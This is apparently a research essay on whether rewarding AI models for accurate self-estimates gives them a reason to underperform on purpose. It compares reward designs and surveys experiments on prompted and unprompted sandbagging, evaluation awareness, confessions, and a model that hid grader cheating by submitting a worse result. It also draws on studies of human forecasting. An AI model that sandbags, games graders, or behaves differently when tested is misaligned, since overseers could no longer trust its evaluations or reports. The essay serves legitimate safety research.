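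The correctness reward works against sandbagging to match a low estimate by training the model to do its best after any estimate, but this works only if some attempts succeed. Once the model always writes "Unknown" after stating 0%, all its attempts in that situation score the same, and training has no success to reinforce.

The safer solution is to hide the estimate from the model during the attempt. The trainer collects the estimate, then gives the model the problem again in a fresh conversation and scores the estimate against that attempt. The model succeeds 30% of the time whatever estimate it gave, so an estimate of 0% receives an average penalty of 0.30 and an estimate of 30% receives 0.21. The trainer also has to remove any reasoning that led to the estimate, since a note such as "this is too hard, so I'll guess" could affect the attempt as much as the number does.

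If the attempt has to follow the estimate in the same conversation, the trainer can apply both rewards to the estimate and only the correctness reward to the attempt. An estimate that discourages the model then earns less of the correctness reward, but this deters such estimates only if the correctness reward is large enough. With a correctness reward of 1, stating 30% in the example earns 0.09 and stating 0% earns 0. With a correctness reward of 0.5, they earn −0.06 and −0.05, so the discouraging estimate earns more.

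### Agents that estimate at every step

Hathidara's agents are a harder case because they state their chance of success throughout a task, so every estimate except the last comes before further actions. In training on live tasks, Hathidara gives each step a single reward that combines the task's final result with the accuracy of the confidence stated at that step. The formula has no mask between the step's action and its confidence, so the reward is coupled.

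Two features of the formula limit the danger. First, in the basic version, success earns 1 and the Brier score has a weight of 1, so an agent can't increase its total reward by failing on purpose. Second, each action's reward includes the score for the confidence stated at that step, but not the scores for earlier estimates. An agent that stated 10% on its first move gets no credit on its twentieth move for making that first estimate come true.

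Hathidara also added a small bonus for middling confidence to stop estimates from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With the weights used, the best estimate on a hopeless task becomes about 14%. At that confidence, the reward for success is about 0.29 higher than for failure. The bonus makes the estimates slightly inaccurate but preserves an incentive to try.

On household tasks, the untrained agent succeeded 20.1% of the time, and agents trained with the four calibration rewards succeeded between 18.9% and 20.3%. This is weak evidence that the training created no incentive to underperform, because the training also rewarded success and didn't raise it. It may have been too brief to teach the agent either to succeed or to fail. A run in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, is more informative because success rose from 14.6% to 26.2% while the agent was also being rewarded for accurate estimates.

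### Results recorded before training

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed labels, which the model can't change during training. They label a mathematics problem solvable if the original model succeeded in at least one of five attempts. For multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess correctly, they require at least three of five. The model gets a reward of 1 if its decision to solve or delegate matches the label and -1 if it doesn't.

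Yang and colleagues then measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning preserved 100.8% on mathematics and 102.0% on science. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given responses, preserved 33.7% on mathematics and 19.9% on science when the response was only the label. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way kept 2.1% on mathematics and 0.6% on science.

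Underperforming to match a low self-estimate can't explain these losses, because fine-tuning gave the models no reward for failing. It repeatedly trained them to respond to a problem with a single decision, and it changed the same weights they used to solve problems. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model agreed more and more closely with the original science labels while its accuracy on the questions collapsed. Its decisions therefore increasingly described what the model could do before fine-tuning, rather than what it could do now.

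Fine-tuning reduced accuracy less when the training responses were longer and included reasons for the models' decisions. Those models kept between 82.6% and 90.5% of their accuracy on average. The reinforcement learning runs used a learning rate ten times lower, which may account for part of the difference between the two methods. But even when Yang and colleagues allowed the lower rate for fine-tuning, the smallest model lost more than a quarter of its mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning also included a penalty for diverging from the original model.

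An average can stay the same while a model gets worse at some problems and better at others, so Yang and colleagues also checked individual problems. For each of 4,848 pairs of problem and trained model, they compared 32 attempts before training with 32 attempts after it. Only 32 pairs showed a clear change, all in programming. The check could have missed small changes. It also used a separate prompt for solving, so it doesn't show how well a model performs right after judging that it can't solve a problem.

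Fixed labels go out of date if the model improves. Suppose a model could solve 30% of a problem set when the trainer made the labels and can now solve 60%, including all the original 30%. If the trainer keeps using the old labels, the model learns to delegate half the problems it can now solve. This doesn't reward failing, but it produces estimates that are too low, which would make failing worthwhile if a developer later added a poorly designed coupled reward.

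Hathidara's second training method uses fixed outcomes too. The agent sees positions from recorded games, chooses an action and states a confidence, but the action is never carried out. The recorded result serves as the label, so the agent can't make its estimate come true. In a simulated online shop, the chance that a step from a successful game got a higher confidence than a step from a failed one rose from 46% to 85%. A predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output reached 80%, so the agent may have partly learned to notice how far the game had gone.

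The method also rewards the agent for repeating the recorded action, even when the recorded game ended in failure. The agent could therefore learn to copy moves from failed games and perform worse, even though the calibration reward gives it no reason to fail.

### Probes, adapters and second models

A developer can leave the model's problem-solving weights unchanged and train something else to make the estimate. One option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model has processed a problem and predicts whether the model can solve it. Another is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be attached for estimating and removed for solving.

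In Yang and colleagues' experiments, both were less accurate than retraining the whole model with reinforcement learning. The scores below are for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They weight solvable and unsolvable problems equally, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Estimator | Mathematics, 1.7B / 4B | Science, 1.7B / 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Adapter, supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
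| Whole model, supervised fine-tuning | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Whole model, reinforcement learning | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.67 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best estimates come from changing the solver's own weights. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because they trained the adapters with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned the whole model on similar examples, it did better than the adapter in three of four cases, mostly by a small margin. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, and an adapter trained that way might do nearly as well.

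A second model can also make the estimates, but it has to learn about the particular model that will do the work. Yang and colleagues took a model trained to assess an 8-billion-parameter solver and applied its decisions to a 1.7-billion-parameter solver. Those decisions kept problems for the small solver 11 percentage points more often than it could solve them. When the assessing model was trained for the small solver, the gap was only 0.3 points. Ma and colleagues tried a small network that estimated confidence from statistics about the generated text. Given one right and one wrong answer on AIME 2024, it assigned higher confidence to the right one 64% of the time, compared with 91% for DCPO.

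A developer can also get estimates without training the model to make them, by having it solve a problem five times and checking how often the answers agree. This method uses no calibration reward, so it can't teach the model to fail. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.78 on mathematics and 0.75 on science, compared with 0.80 and 0.64 for decisions the model learned to make through reinforcement learning. However, it requires five full solutions, while the trained model needed only about 150 tokens to make its decision on a mathematics problem.

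Using a separate model to estimate performance removes the incentive for underperformance only if the solver can't see the estimate. If the solver sees a low estimate and gives up, the estimate becomes accurate, so rewarding accuracy will favour low estimates, just as it does when one model both estimates and solves.

### Paying an estimate relative to a rival's

Hudson designed zero-sum training for a different problem, in which a decision-maker asks an AI what would follow from each of several actions. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. A predictor scored only on the chosen action can score higher by understating the first action's chance of success, so that the decision-maker chooses the second, whose results are easier to predict. Hudson therefore uses several predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others.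 If they have all learned the true probabilities, switching to a more predictable action raises every predictor's score equally, so none gains by causing the switch.

Hudson tested this with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without a rival, the network became better at predicting the chosen action, but its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Accuracy and results both kept improving when the network had a rival, which could be a frozen copy of the network or the same network with some of its units randomly switched off.

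With self-estimates, what a model can gain by failing depends on how far its estimate is from its rival's. If the model states q, its rival states r and the model succeeds with probability p, the model's expected reward under the Brier score is

(r − p)² − (q − p)² = r² − q² − 2p(r − q).

When the model and its rival give equal estimates, the reward is zero whatever the model does, so the model gains nothing by failing. When the model's estimate, q, is lower than the rival's, r, the model can increase its expected reward by lowering p, its probability of answering correctly. Adding a reward of 2(r − q) for a correct answer cancels this incentive. If the estimates never differ by more than 5 percentage points, a correctness reward of 0.1 is enough. If the rival states 100% and the model states 0%, the correctness reward must be 2, twice what is required when the model is trained on the Brier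 score without a rival.

Using an exact copy of the model as the rival removes the incentive to fail, but it doesn't work with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hudson's networks can learn from an exact copy because their training procedure calculates how a small change in the prediction would affect the score while the copy stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a final reward. If the rival always makes the same estimate as the model, that reward is always zero and the model learns nothing. If the rival makes different estimates, the model can learn, but it again has an incentive to fail.

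Zero-sum training could carry over more fully if someone other than the model decided how hard it tried, and both predictors gave estimates for each level of effort. A developer can approximate this by limiting how much the model reasons or choosing its tools, but the model still decides how well to use its reasoning and tools.

### Rewarding a report after the fact

OpenAI has applied a similar separation to reports of misconduct. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists what the task required and whether the answer complied. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the confession only for honesty and doesn't penalize the model for anything in it. Honestly admitting to sandbagging increases the model's reward.

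*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying. The model might also fool the confession judge half the time with a false confession, but an honest one can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge can confirm an honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly has the higher expected reward.

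One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules, but the model's confessions rose to nearly 100% accuracy even though the same judge graded them.

Rewarding confessions could encourage misconduct, much as rewarding accurate self-prediction can encourage underperformance. Barak and colleagues note that blatant, intentional misconduct should be the easiest kind to confess convincingly. If the reward for the confession also shaped the answer, a model could learn to misbehave so that it had something easy to admit. To prevent this, developers need to keep the confession's reward from reinforcing the answer, as DCPO does with the reward for confidence.

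The comparison has limits, because a confession describes a past attempt, while a self-estimate may have to predict a future one. A confession could reveal that a model answered wrongly on purpose, but one result suggests that it may not fully explain why. In a sandbagging test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it appeared to confess less fully on this test than before. Barak and colleagues read the cases and found that most were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not saying that it did so to stay below the limit.

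### Separation or a larger correctness reward

The table compares the designs on a problem that a model can solve 30% of the time. It shows the expected reward for an honest attempt and for failing on purpose. For DCPO, it shows only the reward applied to the answer.

| Design | State 30% and do one's best | State 0% and fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score plus a correctness reward of 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
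| DCPO's answer reward | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score against fixed results | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Brier score relative to a rival that states 30% | 0 | 0.09 |

The difference between masking and a correctness reward of 1 grows on harder problems. At an ability of 5%, an honest attempt gains 0.05 under DCPO's answer reward and only 0.0025 under the coupled reward. If a length penalty takes 0.01 off the reward for trying, giving up scores higher when ability is below 1% with masking, compared with 10% under the coupled reward. Scoring estimates against fixed results removes the incentive to fail but doesn't reward success, so the trainer has to reward or preserve problem-solving ability in some other way.

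A sufficiently large correctness reward uses current results, so it needs no old labels, and it preserves the model's incentive to answer correctly even after the model has seen its estimate. Bonus schemes that always pay people more for better results, whatever they forecast, work on the same principle. Raising the correctness reward well above 1 also strengthens the incentive on hard problems, but calibration may improve more slowly.

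Masking also doesn't isolate the estimate completely. The confidence and the answer come from the same weights, so an update meant for the confidence can make the model better or worse at solving problems. When Ma and colleagues stopped using the group's success rate in the confidence target but kept the masks, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. This may be chance variation between runs, but shared weights can also cause such a drop. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour changed that behaviour. Unlike a badly designed coupled reward, these side effects don't systematically push the model towards failure. A trainer can look for them by measuring accuracy separately after each stage of training.

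A model that has come to value high scores for their own sake would be a more serious problem. Masking controls which tokens each reward changes, but such a model might add the rewards together and choose the behaviour with the highest total. It would then fail on purpose whenever a coupled design with rewards of the same size would favour doing so. DCPO avoids this because a right answer earns 1 and the confidence score can't lower the total by more than that. Trainers who use masks can therefore guard against both problems by making the correctness reward as large as a coupled design would require.

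A model could manipulate fixed labels if the trainer updates them, for example by remeasuring the model's ability after every round of training. A model optimizing for its future estimate rewards could deliberately fail every measurement, so that every label became "delegate", and then earn a perfect score by delegating everything. Yang and colleagues' method wouldn't teach this directly, because the trainer doesn't use the measurement attempts to update the model. The model would have to work out the plan itself or acquire it some other way.

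Hudson lists several ways a predictor could start influencing outcomes even though training doesn't directly reward it for doing so. It might learn to search for whatever earns the best score, or it might learn from historical data and then infer, once in use, that it can affect the events it predicts. Developers could add to the problem by repeatedly keeping the models with the best scores. For example, if a company trains many versions of a model on fixed labels and keeps the one whose estimates best match its performance on new attempts, it is selecting partly for models that make their estimates come true.

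The trainer therefore has to choose between current labels and labels the model can't influence. As a compromise, the trainer can first train the solver for correctness, then freeze a copy and measure its success rates before any training on estimates begins. Yang and colleagues did something similar in a follow-up experiment on delegation, in which frozen copies of a small and a large model supplied all the answers. If the solver later improves, the trainer can freeze and measure a new copy, as long as the new solver hasn't learned from rewards for its estimates.

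## Whether models can hit a chosen low score, and whether they do so unasked

A reward that makes failing worthwhile matters only if models can act on it, and the skill required depends on what they have to predict. To match an estimate of 0%, a model only has to write "Unknown". To match a predicted score of 40 out of 100, it must know roughly which questions it can solve, be able to get 40 right and the rest wrong, and be inclined to do this without instructions. Researchers have mostly studied these requirements separately, and seldom in connection with self-estimates.

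### How well models know their own ability

Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 questions, believes it can solve 80, and aims for a score of 40. It picks half the questions at random, does its best on those and deliberately gets the rest wrong. It expects 40 right answers and gets about 25. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence would make a sandbagging model score below its target, and that the models they tested in 2025 would probably miss by enough for evaluators to notice.

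How far the model misses its target depends on how it chooses which questions to answer correctly. If it could rank them perfectly by difficulty, it would answer only the 40 it was surest of and score exactly 40, even if it greatly overestimated how many it could get right overall. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were better than chance at ranking programming tasks by difficulty, so a model that chose its questions carefully would undershoot by less than the example suggests.

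Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking tasks. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and also seemed to rank tasks better. Most Claude models still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

Experience of failure helped only some models. In the experiment with nine contracts, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time after a run in which it could solve only half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts by the fifth offer, but its average estimate fell only a little, so it had mainly become more cautious. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models attempt 499 software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, and update their estimates of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less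 overconfident, and models that reason before acting did no better than the others. An agent that tried to make its result on a long task match its initial forecast would therefore often misjudge how close it was to succeeding.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives more recent figures from a test of factual knowledge. Without web search, the model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly. It declined to answer the other 26.6%, which is about half of the questions it didn't get right. Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model, declined only about a fifth of the questions it didn't get right. Declining is a rough measure of self-knowledge, because it also depends on how willing a model is to guess. Anthropic adds that a problem in Sonnet 5's training run may have affected its results.

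### Telling a model what score to get

The most direct test of whether a model can control its score is to name a score and see whether the model reaches it. Van der Weij and colleagues began this line of work in 2024. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes their findings that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on other tests, and that a model or its developer could shape the scores at will. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a later experiment on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The researchers measured each model's normal score, named a target accuracy in the prompt and compared the two results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily when told to.

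Results for more recent models are less consistent. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. A model doesn't need to know its own ability to hit such a target, since it can get 60% of its normal score by doing its best on 60% of the questions and failing the rest on purpose. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the last column for a small open model that the researchers retrained.

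| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B, told to underperform | Qwen3.5-4B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | 35.6% |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | 1.2% | 1.2% | not reported | 23.7% |

To meet the four requests, Claude Opus 5 should have scored about 77%, 58%, 39% and 19%. Its score did not respond to the first two requests and overshot the other two, and it missed the targets by 24 points on average. The small model's score hardly changed with any request.

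One possible explanation is that a model can't count its failures when it sees each question in a separate conversation. To reach 60%, it would have to fail at random with the right frequency. If it makes the same decision every time, its score will drop abruptly from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the requested score gets lower, which is roughly what happened. An agent that could see the whole test or keep notes might do much better, so these results may understate how much control the models have over their scores.

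The lowest scores are the most informative. A model that picks letters without looking at the question gets about 25%, so a score of 1.2% means that the model recognized the right answers and avoided them. Gan and colleagues treat any score clearly below the range that blind answering can produce as strong evidence of this. Such a score doesn't show why the model avoided the right answers, but in this case it was following an instruction.

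A model rewarded only by the Brier score on single questions does best by failing completely, and these frontier models can evidently do that. But they lacked the finer control needed to match a middling score on a whole test.

Training can supply some of that control. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model, using a small set of added weights whose strength they could adjust. After they calibrated the strength on some of the questions, the model's scores on the others came within about two points of the 80% and 60% targets. A reward might therefore teach some control that an instruction doesn't bring out. But the researchers set the strength in this experiment, so the model didn't choose its score. A setting calibrated for 60% also gave scores 17 and 11 points too high on two other benchmarks.

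Role-play can also make a model perform badly. When Gan and colleagues told one frontier model to answer as a beginner, its accuracy fell to 32%, with errors spread naturally over the options. A second model's score changed by a different amount, so role-play didn't give control over the score either. The result suggests why stating a low estimate might itself lower performance, since the model may then answer like someone who is unlikely to succeed.

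### Crude and unfinished attempts to fail

Small models told to underperform often have little control over their scores. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The prompt told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored this and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 49% to 30% in economics and from 26% to 16% in law, mostly because it favoured the middle of the list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. No model scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

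In a follow-up, Cacioli rotated the options so that each right answer moved to a different letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72% of the questions right when the answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall under normal instructions. The preference was less clear on single questions. Llama kept the same letter after rotation on only 37% of them, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following position. A model that fails like this doesn't choose its score, because the score depends on where the right answers are placed.

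The pilot also included a more specific instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics then fell to 2.4%, from 55% under normal instructions, and Phi's fell to 3%. Both models could tell which answers to avoid, but didn't avoid them when given the vaguer instruction to underperform. Llama, by contrast, stayed above 10% even with the specific instruction. Training can teach a model to fail without any instruction, as it did with Tan and colleagues' small models.

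Some models write out a plan to fail but then answer correctly. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) gave models a reason to score badly and searched their written reasoning for signs that they intended to. The analysis covered only questions that the model got right under normal conditions. The figures below are the share of those questions on which the reasoning showed such signs but the answer was still right.

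| Task | Intent to fail, but a right answer |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | about 4–8% |
| School mathematics problems | about 24–42% |
| General knowledge | about 42–78% |
| Programming | 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 0% for Llama-3.3-70B |

On the programming problems, GPT-4o-mini planned specific bugs but submitted working code. In one multiple-choice case, a model wrote that it would choose B to protect itself, then chose A, the correct answer. Chaudhary suggests that failing is easiest when the model already has the answer and only has to pick a different letter. But Llama carried out every sabotage it planned on the programming problems, where its accuracy fell from 87% to zero, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

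These figures probably overstate how often models abandoned a plan, because Chaudhary's classifier also counted reasoning in which a model recognized an evaluation but didn't intend to fail it. The results are still a reason to check a model's submitted answers as well as its plans. A model trying to match a low self-estimate could likewise submit the right answer despite its plan, and receive a large Brier penalty.

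### Underperformance that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, researchers either told the model to fail or gave it a reason to, so the results don't show whether a model would fail on purpose without either. Developers look for evidence of that mainly in transcripts of their own tests.

Anthropic lightly audited Claude Sonnet 5's transcripts from some of its dangerous-capability evaluations and generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. In the clearest case, which involved no self-estimate, a version of the model without the usual safeguards considered giving a superficial answer to a biology task, saying in its reasoning that a full answer could be dangerous. It then noted that the task was probably a test and decided to make more of an effort.

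Anthropic gives no rate for such cases. This kind of audit can also miss a model that gives a weak answer on purpose without writing that it intends to. Chaudhary's results suggest that an auditor can also make the opposite error and find an intention that never affected the answer.

Another Anthropic model came closer to matching an expected score. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model used leaked answers to build unfairly accurate predictors, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious." Choosing a result that it thought would look plausible took some judgement about what score to aim for. However, the model was trying to hide cheating, and the result it submitted may still have been better than honest work would have produced. This one case shows that a model can lower its score without being asked, but it doesn't show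 how common the behaviour is.

Asking models directly whether they sandbag is an unreliable alternative. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models and models known to sandbag 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the ordinary models, wrongly answered yes to three, including whether its training had taught it to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to six. Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made no such errors, so the reliability of a confession depends heavily on the model.

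Audits of test transcripts have a further weakness if models behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the model's behaviour changed. Awareness of a test might lead a model to try harder, put in less effort or behave better.

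In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about the measurement, which is not sandbagging, but a sandbagging model would also have to adjust its behaviour to a measurement.

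### When a model gives up because it expects to fail

A model can give a low estimate and then fail without trying to match the estimate. In an informal test, an independent researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems to solve without running code. The problems ranged from multiplying two three-digit numbers to multiplying two 14-digit numbers, and the model had to state its confidence before attempting each one. It stated 92% for the first problem, 15% for the six-digit one and less than 0.5% from eight digits upwards. It solved four and gave up on the rest, describing the task as practically impossible.

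The researcher then told the model to attempt every problem with full effort and to solve each one by two methods until the results agreed. The model solved all twelve, though its stated confidence for the last six was still below 1%. A milder change, telling the model that another copy had solved all twelve, raised the number of right answers only to six or seven.

The researcher ran each condition four times through an ordinary chat website, discarded the outlier and averaged the other three. That is far too few runs to estimate how often models give up on tasks they could do. The successful prompt also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. But a model can't get a 27-digit product right by luck, so a few correct answers are enough to show that Claude could solve problems it had called hopeless. The evidence for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash is weaker.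 They showed a similar pattern, but they sometimes answered hard problems without showing any working, and the researcher couldn't rule out that they had run code.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite fault, overconfidence, on programming tasks. The difference may come from what models have read about AI systems in general. Older language models were notoriously bad at long multiplication, and a newer model could have absorbed that reputation from its training text. This would fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models know more about AI systems in general than about themselves. The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Claude gave itself a 0.1% chance on nine-digit problems when the researcher asked only for an estimate, but 15% to 25% when asked to state its confidence and then prove it.

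If Claude had been trying to prove its estimates right, it should not have solved the last six problems. At 1% confidence, a right answer has a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum, while giving up has a penalty of 0.0001. Claude kept working because the instructions demanded it, and its estimates turned out to be badly wrong. This is consistent with it having stopped the first time because it saw no point in continuing. This evidence isn't conclusive, since nobody was scoring the estimates and a firm instruction might also override a learned habit of failing.

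A better experiment would include a condition in which nobody asks for an estimate. A model that gives up because it expects to fail should still stop early, since it expects to fail whether or not it says so. A model that has learned to fail in order to match its stated estimates should try harder when it hasn't stated any. The experimenter could also look at easy problems for which the model has mistakenly stated a low probability of success. Low confidence alone should do little harm once the model starts work and finds the problem easy, but a model that has learned to match its estimates would still have a reason to get the answer wrong.

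The distinction can disappear during training. A model that already gives up occasionally after a low estimate produces the responses that a badly designed coupled reward favours, so training could make giving up a habit. Even a correctness reward of 1 does little to prevent this, because at such low confidence a right answer gets barely more reward than giving up. Using labels recorded before training would avoid rewarding the model for giving up, but those labels could be wrong. If the model gave up while the trainer was measuring its ability, the labels would mark problems it could solve as unsolvable, and training would then reward it for repeating that mistake in its self-estimates.

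## What people do when paid or inclined to match their own forecasts

People can also hold back deliberately, and experimenters can explain a payment rule to them and observe how they respond. Employers and economic planners have paid people for forecasts of their own output for decades, so they faced deliberate underperformance long before AI developers did. Psychologists have studied whether people do badly in order to confirm a low expectation when nobody pays them to, and economists have studied how to pay for forecasts without encouraging failure.

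### People who expected to fail

The best-known evidence that people sometimes prefer an expected failure comes from Aronson and Carlsmith's *Performance expectancy as a determinant of actual performance* (1962). They gave people a fake test of social sensitivity with made-up scores, which led some to expect success and others failure. The last score either matched the earlier ones or clashed with them, and participants could then change their answers. Those whose last score clashed with their expectations changed significantly more answers, even when that score was unexpectedly good. Aronson and Carlsmith had predicted this from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that inconsistent beliefs are uncomfortable and that people act to reduce the discomfort.

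Schlappe (1970), in *Performance Expectancy as a Determinant of Actual Performance*, repeated the part of the experiment in which people expect to fail. She showed 46 psychology students 100 cards, each with three photographs, and asked them to pick out the person with schizophrenia. The photographs came from a college yearbook, and there were no right answers. She gave every student scores of 5, 4, 4 and 5 out of 20 on the first four sections, then either 17 or 5 on the last. She then pretended she had forgotten to time the last section and asked the students to redo it. A student who had scored 17 and wanted to fail could change every answer, which would leave at most three right.

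Few students seem to have wanted this. Those who had scored 17 changed 6.6 answers on average, while those who had scored 5 changed 10.6, so both groups behaved as if they wanted a high score. Schlappe also told some students that her study depended on consistent scores, to test whether participants in earlier experiments had failed in order to please the experimenter. This made almost no difference to students who had scored 17. Among those who had scored 5, students with a strong need for approval changed 8.0 answers when she stressed consistency and 13.4 when she stressed personality. They may have gone along with her only when a good score seemed out of reach, but each of these averages comes from five or six students.

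Most earlier replications had also contradicted Aronson and Carlsmith. In Schlappe's review, people acted to confirm a low expectation in three experiments and in one group of a fourth. They went for the higher score in nine other experiments and in another group of that fourth one. Etgen and Rosen (1993), in *Cognitive dissonance*, later used the same set-up to look for physical signs of discomfort and found a change in heart rate but not in skin conductance. Dissonance theory itself remains in dispute. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss their failure to replicate a different, widely used dissonance experiment, though they say that one such failure can't refute the theory.

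People who do unexpectedly well can also raise their expectations instead of lowering their performance. In *You Were Better Than Expected* (2022), participants who received good feedback after a run of bad feedback reported higher expectations than those who kept receiving bad feedback. Once a trainer has recorded a model's self-estimate, the model can match it only by changing its performance.

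None of these participants had to announce a forecast. Announcing one can change behaviour. Psychologists have found that people who wrongly predict what they would otherwise have done often go on to act as they predicted, and that asking people whether they will vote can affect whether they do. But voting depends mostly on willingness, whereas someone who underperforms on a test to match a low prediction has to give up a higher score, which most people want.

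### Paying people to forecast their own scores

Clark and Friesen (2003), in *Rational Expectations of Own Performance*, paid 239 students in New Zealand for accurate forecasts and checked whether they lost on purpose. One task was to search a spreadsheet for the highest point of a hidden mathematical surface, and the other was to decode five-letter words. The students played sets of ten one-minute rounds and predicted how many they would win. In some sessions a student won a round by reaching a fixed standard, and in others the best five of twelve students won.

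Each win earned 2 points. In most sessions a student who predicted P wins and got W also earned

5 − (P − W)²/20

points for accuracy. At the end, the points determined the student's chance of getting a prize of $30 instead of $8.

Clark and Friesen saw that students could exploit this in two ways. A student might make an honest but pessimistic forecast and then throw rounds after reaching it, like the committed model described earlier, or might forecast low from the start, intending to throw rounds, like the planning model. To prevent both, Clark and Friesen made every win add more points than it could take away from the accuracy payment. A win earned 2 points, while each additional round of error reduced the accuracy payment by less than that, from 0.05 points for the first round to 0.95 for the tenth. If a win had earned only 0.5 points, a student who had predicted two wins would have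 done best to stop at seven, because an eighth would have reduced the accuracy payment by 0.55 points.

Clark and Friesen also ran four sessions in which forecasts earned nothing, and compared students' effort with that in sessions that paid for accuracy. All four used the competitive format, in which five of the twelve students win each round however hard they all try, so the number of wins can't be used to measure effort. The researchers instead looked at how students played, including how many keys they pressed, how often they repeated wrong guesses and how far they moved across the spreadsheet. They found no difference in effort. Students paid for accuracy made slightly lower first forecasts on the spreadsheet task, but the difference was not quite significant even at the 10% level.

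Many students could have matched their forecasts by holding back. When they decoded words against a fixed standard, they predicted between 3.6 and 3.7 wins on average for the second set, even after playing the first, and won between 4.8 and 5.3. A student who predicted three wins and got five lost 0.2 points for accuracy and gained 4 for the extra wins. The published version of the study, *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance* (Clark and Friesen, 2009), reports that average forecasts were accurate or too low far more often than they were too high. If a payment rewarded accuracy more than wins, students who underestimated themselves, as the word decoders did, would have more reason to hold back than the overconfident models that Barkan and colleagues tested.

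The experiment shows that people can earn money for accurate forecasts and still do their best when the payments favour winning. It doesn't show what they would do if losing paid better, because Clark and Friesen designed the payments so that it never did. They write that a larger reward for accuracy might lead people to underperform. The small reward they used was mainly meant to improve forecasts, but paid forecasts were no more accurate than unpaid ones. A forecast wrong by two rounds cost only a tenth as much as losing one round, so students had little reason to think hard about their forecasts.

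### A bonus that rewards high forecasts

In the older Soviet system, planners set a target for each enterprise and paid a bonus for meeting it. Managers therefore had a strong reason to forecast low, and they tried to convince planners that little was possible. Planners needed to know in advance what each enterprise would supply, so they kept targets rather than simply paying for output. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target and made the bonus depend on the choice. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) worked out how this affects a manager's incentives.

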